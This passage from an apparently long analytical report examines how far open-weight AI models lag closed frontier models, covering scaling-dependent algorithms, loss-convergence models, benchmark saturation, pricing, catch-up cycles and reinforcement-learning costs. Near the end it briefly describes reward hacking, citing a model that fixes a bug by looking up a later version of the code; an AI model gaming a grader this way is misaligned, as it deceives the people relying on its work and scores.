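The lower cost of following explains how a developer with little money can stay close to the frontier, but it is weaker evidence that the developer will catch up. The closer a follower gets, the fewer of the leader's results remain to copy. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai also suggest that followers still do a lot of exploration themselves.

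### Methods that work better at scale

Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, which favors the developers with the most compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example in which a method doubles efficiency in a small run and improves it 1,000-fold in a run ten billion times larger.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of past progress was of this kind. They removed modern improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two, and the combined saving from several of them hardly changed with scale. They then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much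 compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to 2023 training scales and added the gain from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. These two changes accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The total gain was more than 3,000-fold at that scale but perhaps only 20-fold in a very small training run. A developer with little compute would therefore have benefited much less than the published rates suggest. It might also never discover such methods, because they can look unremarkable in small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until a developer has enough compute to use them.

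The disadvantage is probably much smaller for the best open-weight developers, because they are perhaps 10 or 30 times behind in compute, not millions of times. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 63 percent a year when training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, ten times as much compute would make the advantage slightly more than twice as large. If a new method scaled the same way, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would get almost half of the leader's efficiency gain. In the lag formula, that difference corresponds to three to four months.

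Even this figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or reinforcement learning, which may depend on scale more or less than improvements in network design do.

Secrecy gives the leaders a further advantage. OpenAI and Anthropic can adopt Kimi Delta Attention from Moonshot's papers while keeping methods of their own unpublished. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold among major developers, and that company-specific methods contributed about as much to the drop as shared ones. However, some companies that release open weights also have such methods. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both publish the weights of small models, had the largest company advantages in the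 data.

Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 percent of frontier models' performance to training compute, which leaves efficiency a much smaller role than it has in cheaper models. Their data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, an innovation that followers copied within months.

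## The case for convergence: flattening returns and commoditization

The leaders' advantage in compute may become worth less over time. Closed and open-weight models could then become hard to tell apart, even if the leaders kept outspending everyone else and stayed several months ahead. People who expect this usually combine three arguments:

- As models improve, each further tenfold increase in compute makes less difference.
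- Models become good enough for most tasks, so buyers stop noticing which one is better.
- Cheap open-weight models cut the leaders' profits, so the leaders invest less.

Any of these can be true without the others. For example, more compute could keep producing large improvements while price competition leaves the leading labs unable to pay for it.

### A shrinking difference in loss

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, turned the argument about compute into a model. They start from a scaling law for loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text:

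L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. No amount of compute removes the 1.7, because text is never fully predictable. A tenfold increase in compute reduces the rest by only about 30 percent.

They then compare a poor ("meek") developer, who spends $1,000 on every model, with a rich one who starts at the same level and spends 3.57 times as much each year. At the start, $1,000 buys 10^20 operations. Every year, better chips give both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute go 2.8 times as far. The poor developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the rich developer's 14-fold. The formula then gives these results:

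| Year | Rich developer's spending | Poor developer's loss | Rich developer's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $581,000 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $338 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $196 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The difference in loss peaks after about three years and four months. It then shrinks because both losses approach 1.7, even though the rich developer spends almost 200 million times as much by year 15.

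Real open-weight developers are much closer to the leaders than this. Suppose a follower trains with 10^25 operations and the leader with 10^26, and each increases its effective compute 14-fold a year. The difference in loss falls from 0.043 to less than 0.006 in five years. But the lag stays at ten and a half months, because the follower always needs that long to increase its effective compute tenfold. Models can therefore converge in loss without any change in the lag.

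The result assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from better algorithms. The speed of convergence depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the difference peaks only after about ten years.

The historical evidence in the paper is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and the best score among models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens converged quickly. But this comparison concerns what a user can afford to run, which improves faster than what a developer can afford to train. When the researchers used parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

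Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their model applies to training on model-generated text or to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training adjusts it according to a reward. They expect convergence because all models approach the same target, the distribution of human text, but a model that learns from its own attempts has no such fixed target.

### From loss to useful work

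Buyers care about what a model can do, so the argument also needs a link between loss and capability. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. On that curve, the gap in scores between rich and poor developers follows the same path as the gap in loss. If a task has several steps and the model must get every one right, the rich developer's advantage lasts longer.

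All three later joined Fogelson and colleagues on the 2026 paper that found some measures converge and others do not. A simple calculation in that paper shows how the same difference in loss can lead to either result. When loss is close to its floor, a model's error rate on a task is roughly proportional to how far the loss is above that floor. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts errors by about 30 percent, however rare they already are, and halving them takes about 90 times as much compute. The length of task a model can complete half the time is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step.

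A leader with ten times the follower's compute can therefore always handle tasks about 1.4 times as long. When the follower manages 10-hour tasks, the leader manages 14-hour ones, and when the follower reaches 100 hours, the leader reaches 143. The gap in hours keeps growing even as the difference in loss disappears.

Progress has been faster than this calculation implies. If effective compute grew 14-fold a year, task length would grow by only 50 percent a year. But the evaluation group METR found that the length of software tasks the best models complete half the time doubled about every seven months, more than tripling each year. If effective compute alone explained that trend, a model with a tenfold advantage could complete tasks almost three times as long. More likely, some of the gain came from training that the loss formula leaves out, such as reinforcement learning. Either way, the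 formula understates how much abilities have improved, so a small difference in loss is weak evidence that two models are equally useful.

### Saturated tests and saturated tasks

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that using ten times as much compute adds only one or two percentage points on MMLU-Pro for the largest models. But its fitted curve levels off near 95 percent, and no score can exceed 100, so gains have to shrink as scores approach the limit. Even an improvement from 90 to 92 percent eliminates a fifth of a model's mistakes.

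Evaluators need harder tests to find out whether ability itself has stopped improving. For example, CAISI found hardly any gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on mathematics problems, but a wide one on PortBench. Good scores can also overstate how useful a model is. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on the set of agent benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but their firm, SemiAnalysis, still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

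The best closed models also have room to improve on ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65 percent. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that neither of those newer models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff.

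Individual tasks can saturate much earlier. Chess programs keep improving, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so a stronger program does not help someone who only wants to beat people. Some uses of language models may have reached that point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but recommended Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, wrote that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. They built their benchmark around fields where they expect stronger models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading.

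In some of those fields, a small advantage can decide the outcome. A trading firm, for example, gains little from a model almost as good as its competitor's, even if both score 99 percent on a test. Convergence is therefore most likely for routine work with a clear standard of "good enough", and least likely where users compete with each other or keep taking on harder projects.

### Prices and profits

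Open-weight models may also affect how fast the frontier moves. On July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning capital spending. Ball was the company's head of strategic futures, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

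Nathan Lambert agreed in Interconnects and explained how this could happen. Strong open-weight models limit what closed developers can charge, which leaves them less profit to put into new models. Investors then expect the companies to be worth less in the long run, so raising money becomes harder. Lambert expects this to slow progress toward the most powerful AI, but not to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Both writers had a stake in the subject, since Ball's employer sells closed models and Lambert used to build open ones.

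Cloutier and colleagues described the same worry among investors. If open models stay capable enough at a fraction of the cost, AI models could become a commodity that buyers choose only by price. That would be disastrous for closed developers' profit margins, though Cloutier and colleagues think these companies' outlook is better than it might first appear. Demand for open models is already large. Fireworks, which runs them for other companies, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice as many as OpenAI's API was processing at the end of March.

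Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* illustrates the economics with three suppliers of an identical product. Each can make 10 units, but their costs per unit are $10, $15 and $20. Buyers want 25 units at $20, so all three suppliers charge $20. The lowest-cost supplier earns $10 a unit, while the highest-cost supplier earns nothing and has no money for research or debt. In AI, a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model has no training costs to recover, so it can survive on a price slightly above the cost of running the model. A closed developer that has to match that price can pay for its next model only if its running costs are lower.

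Closed developers' costs may well be lower. Stratechery argues that customers buy correct answers, and that a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it needs more of them. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30, so Kimi loses its price advantage on output if it needs twice as many tokens for the same answer. It reportedly used significantly more tokens than Sol. Leading developers also have months to make a given level of capability cheaper to run before others can offer it. For now, a shortage of compute keeps prices high for everyone.

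Customers do not yet treat open and closed models as interchangeable. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that gives developers access to many models. Open-weight models handled 29 percent of the gateway's tokens but received less than 4 percent of spending, according to *Kimi*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing. So customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models. Some of that difference probably comes from using cheap models for simple, high-volume work. But the open models' share of tokens had almost tripled in two months, and their share of spending could also rise.

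Price cuts are harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 is cheaper than Fable 5.1, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is still about 2.7 times Kimi K3's price. Competition could explain the cut, but so could lower running costs, and in that case Anthropic's margin need not have fallen. Anthropic's revenue was well above its compute bill in the first half of 2026, so it could still invest despite competition from open models.

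### How the leaders' spending could stall

Even without a price war, the leaders could run short of money. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the leaders' spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue keeps up. If it doesn't, the compute gap between rich and poor developers may start to shrink.

Much of the leaders' computing capacity also depends on other companies' borrowing. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, the Financial Policy Committee warned that AI financing was growing very rapidly and was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". This makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread. The committee also noted repeated swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat to Financial* (2026), the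 Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 amount. That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

If investors lost confidence in AI profits, cloud companies would pay more to borrow and might build fewer data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have less computing capacity to rent. The Bank warned about financial stability but did not predict that lending would stop. Anthropic's reserves would protect it for a while, though its spending commitments are far larger.

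According to the lag formula, a slowdown limited to the leaders would shorten the lag substantially. A follower that has a tenth of the leader's compute, but needs only a quarter as much for the same results because it imitates the leader, is about six months behind. If the leader only doubled its compute the next year while the follower quadrupled its own, the lag would fall to a little over three months. But a financial shock could slow open-weight developers just as much, since they also depend on investors, and an equal slowdown on both sides would not shorten the lag.

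### What a plateau would look like

The frontier showed little sign of a plateau in late 2026. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 161 on the ECI in mid-June (ProPakistani, 2026), and Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the frontier would have gained 5 to 6 points in that time, but it gained 13. The exact figure is uncertain because Epoch AI's published scores can change. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Fable 5.1 at 164, while Epoch AI's October newsletter lists it at 166. Even if such changes account for 3 of the 13 points, the frontier moved at almost twice its usual pace.

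OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index that month. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. METR calculated from data on OpenAI's models that loss has also been falling faster since early 2026. The argument from flattening returns predicts a slowdown that has not yet appeared, though five months of fast progress cannot rule out a later plateau.

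If returns to compute did flatten, ECI gains would shrink while the leaders' training compute kept growing about fivefold a year. A year with a gain of less than 6 points, the annual pace before reasoning models, would be much stronger evidence of this than a few months without a new record. The pause after GPT-5 showed that a few months is not enough. With flatter returns, the score gap between open and closed models would narrow even if open models stayed the same number of months behind. New and unpublished tests would have to show the same narrowing, because scores on old tests saturate.

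If a lack of money caused the plateau instead, the leaders' compute growth would slow first and their score gains would slow some months later, but each increase in compute would still bring the usual improvement. If models became commodities, customers with difficult work would no longer pay several times as much for the newest closed model.

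## The case for a steady lag: repeated cycles of lead and catch-up

Greater compute widens the gap and imitation narrows it. If the two effects roughly balance, the gap will fluctuate without closing or growing indefinitely. On this view, a closed developer introduces a new ability, such as reasoning step by step. Other developers then reproduce it and publish models that have it. By then a closed developer has moved on to another, and the cycle repeats.

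Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, noted that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that open models are closer than ever. Lambert thought this talk overblown, since the lag was holding at about six months, and considered a lag of six to nine months by far the most likely future. The steady lag surprised many experts, who had expected the top American labs to pull away because they have vastly more compute and data. Lambert wondered whether the lag holds steady because performance rises only with the logarithm of compute. Under the lag formula, too, a large but constant compute ratio produces a constant lag.

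Followers also have trouble overtaking the leaders. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that imitation mainly helps a lab catch up, and that a lab has to invent better methods to pull ahead. Lambert likewise thinks open models could win only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs.

### Three eras of models

Cloutier and colleagues tried to measure the cycle in August 2026. They divided the history of language models into three eras and chose a separate set of benchmarks for each. They scaled the results on each benchmark so that the era's best was 100, then took each model's unweighted average across the set as its composite score. They ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware people would have used to run each open model when it came out.

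In the early scaling era, from 2022 to 2024, models were tested on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), short programs (HumanEval), general knowledge (TriviaQA) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro). Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 in 2023, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, scoring 86. By December, DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. OpenAI had made it easier to catch up by working on cheaper and faster versions of GPT-4 instead of smarter ones.

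But seven weeks after Llama 3.1 405B came out, OpenAI released o1-preview, which began the era of reasoning models. Competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of obscure expert-level questions, replaced the older tests. DeepSeek's R1 started this era 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2. An updated version, R1-0528, closed that gap in May 2025, but by then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had already advanced the frontier.

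In the agentic era, models carry out long tasks with tools. Cloutier and colleagues measure this era with Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE, BrowseComp-Plus and τ³-banking, which cover software engineering, research and office work. They start it with Claude Opus 4.5, which most experts regarded as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests, so they give a catch-up time for each model.

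| Era | Closed model | First open-weight model to match it | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

The 17 months run from March 2023, when OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.

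### Does catch-up time halve?

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time halves with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent". If so, the lag is shrinking rather than steady. But three eras give only two changes to compare. From the reasoning era to the agentic era, catch-up time fell by less than half, by 44 percent if the starting model is Opus 4.5 and by 29 percent if it is GPT-5.2.

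The result also depends on which closed model represents the early scaling era. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek V3 as its match seven months later. If GPT-4o were the starting model, catch-up time would have risen slightly between the first two eras. The 17-month lag for GPT-3.5 Turbo may also be too long, because Llama 3.1 405B beat it by ten points and a weaker open model could have passed it earlier. Meta had released Llama 3 in April 2024, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

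Open-weight developers may have caught up with o1-preview sooner because they started closer to it. Llama 2's deficit of 35.8 points took a year to close, and R1's deficit of 12.1 points took four months. Both closed at about 3 points a month, though the two scales are not strictly comparable.

The benchmarks are also mostly public, and Cloutier and colleagues concede that developers can easily raise their scores on such tests by training on imitations of the tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks, and its results suggest the opposite trend, in which the gap has grown since early 2025.

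Cloutier and colleagues answer the objection that recent catch-up times look short because closed developers now spend longer on safety testing before a release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. By contrast, even if Mythos was ready by mid-February 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 only 114 days later.

If catch-up time does halve again, an open-weight model would match the first closed model of the next era after 2.4 to 3 months. That would still not be parity, because OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, and at least one newer closed model would probably be out by then. If Ho is right that a training run takes perhaps three months, followers would also have to start training before they had seen the model they were trying to match.

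### The releases of 2026

The events of 2026 are a fair test of the cycle. In late April, the three best open-weight models came out in the same week. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, compared with about 13 points behind the leader a year earlier.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to release the weights on July 27, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Lambert then lowered the estimated lag to three to five months. K3 had come closer to the frontier than any open model since R1, Lambert thought, because Moonshot had scaled up known methods well, whereas R1 had come close because DeepSeek switched to reasoning models faster than many American companies.

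Closed developers then pulled ahead again. Claude Fable 5.1 took first place on the Intelligence Index on September 1, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 followed that month, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Meanwhile, Chinese developers mostly released smaller, faster models, and commentators in China began to ask whether the country's models had lost momentum. The best open-weight model was 12 points behind when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, cutting the gap to 3 points. Willison remarked that no open-weight or soon-to-be-open model had scored so high relative to the frontier before.

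Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, mainly with much more reinforcement learning. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, used Artificial Analysis's results to show that the gains were uneven. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the score rose from 13 to 67 percent, higher than any closed model's. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose only from 47 to 52 percent, and on the physics test CritPt from 23 to 25. Moonshot had caught up in the work that defined the agentic era but had made little progress in research physics. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, had warned in April that a single number for the gap hides this kind of difference.

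Four days after Moonshot's announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced much of the index, and tests with private test sets or withheld answers now made up 60 percent of it. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped from 55 to 46, which put it 12 points behind again, although neither model had changed. The gap was widest on a revised edition of Humanity's Last Exam and on a test of scientific research tasks, where Kimi scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent.

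Part of the cycle may therefore come from changes in the tests. Cloutier and colleagues also switch benchmarks with each era, and benchmarks designed around what the latest closed models can do will tend to show a gap even if the models' underlying abilities have not diverged. Changing benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation, because the lag also rises and falls on fixed scales.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new index, 19 points ahead of Kimi.

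### Why the date of a snapshot matters

The lag drops on the day a record-setting open-weight model comes out, then climbs until the next one. New closed models widen the score gap but do not change this pattern.

Raschka gives the lag on the days Moonshot published its weights and on December 3. The other two figures below follow from these, assuming K3's weights came out on July 27 as planned and no other open-weight model passed K3 on the Progress Index before November.

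| Date in 2026 | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | Moonshot publishes K3's weights | 95 days |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | 131 days |
| November 3 | last day before K3.1 Pro's weights | 194 days |
| November 4 | Moonshot publishes K3.1 Pro's weights | 64 days |
| December 3 | Raschka's calculation | 93 days |

An observer could have reported a lag of more than six months on November 3 and two months the next day. The true peak lag may have been somewhat shorter, since other open-weight models had slightly outscored K3 on the Intelligence Index by October.

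The average lag over a cycle is roughly the lag on release day plus half the time until the next record-setting open release. For K3, that is 95 days plus 50, or almost five months. A measurement taken on release day would have understated the average by 50 days. People often make this mistake because they pay most attention to the gap when a strong open-weight model has just appeared.

The same arithmetic limits how much faster catch-up could shorten the lag. If each open-weight release matched a closed model that was 2.4 months old, but releases still came 100 days apart, the lag would average four months. To bring it much lower, open-weight developers would also have to release record-setting models more often.

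Some trackers measure the lag only on the days models are released. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the lag for each open-weight model that set a new record on the Intelligence Index. The lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and fell to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures suggest rapid narrowing, but they leave out the months between releases. They also share the index's weaknesses. On CAISI's partly private tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

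### Is the average steady?

One complete cycle in 2026 cannot show whether the lag is steady, because the lag would rise and fall within a cycle even if it were growing or shrinking over the long run. Detecting a trend requires comparing the same point in different cycles, or averages over whole cycles.

On release day, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by Raschka's measure, R1 was 130, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the four, but only by a week, and the lags show no sign of halving. The averages also look steady. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the average score gap was 7 points, close to the 8 points in the newer one. In *Prediction*, Dborin found that the lag averaged over 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months, although the lag on the Intelligence Index alone seemed to be heading for zero.

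Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also says that the gap "resets every release cycle", and estimates that open models lag by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. But its figures imply a shrinking lag rather than a steady one, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The private benchmarks instead suggest that the gap is slowly widening.

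The open side of the cycle also depended on very few companies in late 2026. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index, the best models with weights already available scored 32 points, 14 below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without Moonshot's release, the gap to Fable 5.2 would have been about 33 points instead of 19.

Lambert's own forecast allows for a break in the pattern. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert wrote that closed labs may be able to train their models continuously on user feedback, and identified this as a first technical area they could dominate. Lambert had also argued in February that distillation matters less as models learn more from their own experience through reinforcement learning. If that is right, followers will find the next advance harder to copy than the last.

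## Does reinforcement learning favor the richest labs?

Every developer could pretrain its models on much the same internet text, but reinforcement learning (RL) requires someone to write each task, build the software in which the model practises, and pay for the model's attempts. If only rich labs can afford this, the growing role of RL should widen the gap. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect, Lambert said he had expected rising training costs to widen the gap, but that the opposite seemed to be happening.

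### What an RL run uses up

An RL environment is something the model can act on, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with the actions it can take there. Each task adds an instruction and a grader, usually a program that scores the result. The instruction might be to build a table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare that table with a correct one. Training then repeats four steps:

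1. The model attempts the same task many times, often 16 or 64.
2. The grader scores each attempt, often with 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. RL therefore needs a strong base model. If a model solves a task 2 percent of the time, 64 attempts have a 73 percent chance of including at least one success. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is only 6 percent, and the lab wastes most of the compute it spends on that task. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies for Epoch AI, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent. A lead in pretraining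 thus carries over into RL, because the leader's model can learn from tasks that are too hard for a follower's.

Labs also need a training recipe that stays stable over a long run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) comparing methods. Their starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Computing the model's final outputs at higher numerical precision raised the projected maximum success rate from 52 to 61 percent. Any small lab can read the published results, though few could afford to run the comparisons themselves.

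| Input | What more money buys | What labs can share |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | a larger pretraining run | published weights |
| Attempts | more and longer attempts | little, since a model learns mainly from its own |
| Environments and graders | expert-built tasks, sometimes exclusive ones | open collections and tools for making tasks |
| Recipe | more large test runs | papers and code |

### The price of long attempts

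RL began as a small part of training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, with 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75 percent of the compute it had spent on pretraining. From that level, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only a third. Another tenfold increase multiplies the total by about three and a half.

The leading labs began increasing their RL compute early. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI's rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI's rose by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later stages of training. They estimate that Alibaba used about 5 percent as much compute for those later stages as for pretraining. But they also thought that Google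 had used less than 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models of its time, so a lab could sometimes reach the frontier with relatively little RL compute.

Few figures for 2026 are public. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than was used to pretrain the base model. If that becomes normal, trailing labs will no longer be able to catch up in RL by adding a little to their budgets.

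The cost of an attempt depends mostly on its length. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimated that frontier training tasks took about 100,000 tokens per attempt in August 2025 and expected 500,000 a year later. At the longer length, running a task once with 64 attempts costs $480 at $15 per million tokens. If a lab uses the task five times in research and production, it costs $2,400. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, and the argument supports charging more for them. The $15 was the public price of Grok 4, which includes a profit margin that a lab would not pay on its own chips.

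Raschka reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American open-weight developer, put most of the later training of its Inkling model into RL and collected more than 30 million attempts. At Erdil and colleagues' price, 30 million attempts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $225 million, though Inkling's attempts may have been fairly short. That sum is about 6 percent of what Moonshot raised in July 2026, but three quarters of MiniMax's research and development spending for the first half of the year. It is little more than 1 percent of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026. A well-funded follower could therefore pay for one large run, while OpenAI could pay for that run and many experiments.

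Long attempts also teach the model very little per token. In a task that a model either passes or fails, the score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that RL at the frontier yields around a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining. A bit about whether a whole plan worked may be far more useful than a bit about the next word, so RL can still be worthwhile. But a lab that wants its models to do longer jobs has to pay for more compute to get each bit.

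### Who gets the environments

Building environments has become an industry, and much of its output is private. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them, most of which keep their products closed and serve one to three customers. Anthropic was often the first customer and signed exclusive contracts. Barber and Denain collected typical prices:

- A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000.
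- Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, with rare ones reaching $20,000.
- An exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a shared one.

Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. That would mean $60 million to $450 million. One supplier, the training company micro1, also said in October 2026 that it would spend $1 billion on company data to build practice environments (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

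Even the larger figures are small compared with what the leaders spend on compute. At $200 to $2,000 a task, a library of 100,000 tasks would cost $20 million to $200 million. Followers can also buy shared environments for a quarter or a fifth of what leaders pay for exclusive ones. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge, one of the largest suppliers, sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments contributed a great deal to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

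But when Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April 2026, the labs seemed to use surprisingly little outside data, though Brand was unsure how much to trust what the labs told them. By July, the two were hearing of new Chinese suppliers and of labs wanting to buy. Brand thought Chinese labs might be getting the same environments as their American rivals, only later and at a discount.

Good environments require more than money. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the job. For instance, a model asked to fix a bug may look up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One lab researcher complained that many website copies were too buggy to be useful. Suppliers could find experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them and check their work. Even so, a supplier that has solved these problems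 can sell its environments to a follower.

Labs can generate many coding tasks automatically. The public project SWE-rebench started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. It kept those with a clear description and a test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Buying that many tasks at commercial prices would have cost $5 million to $49 million.

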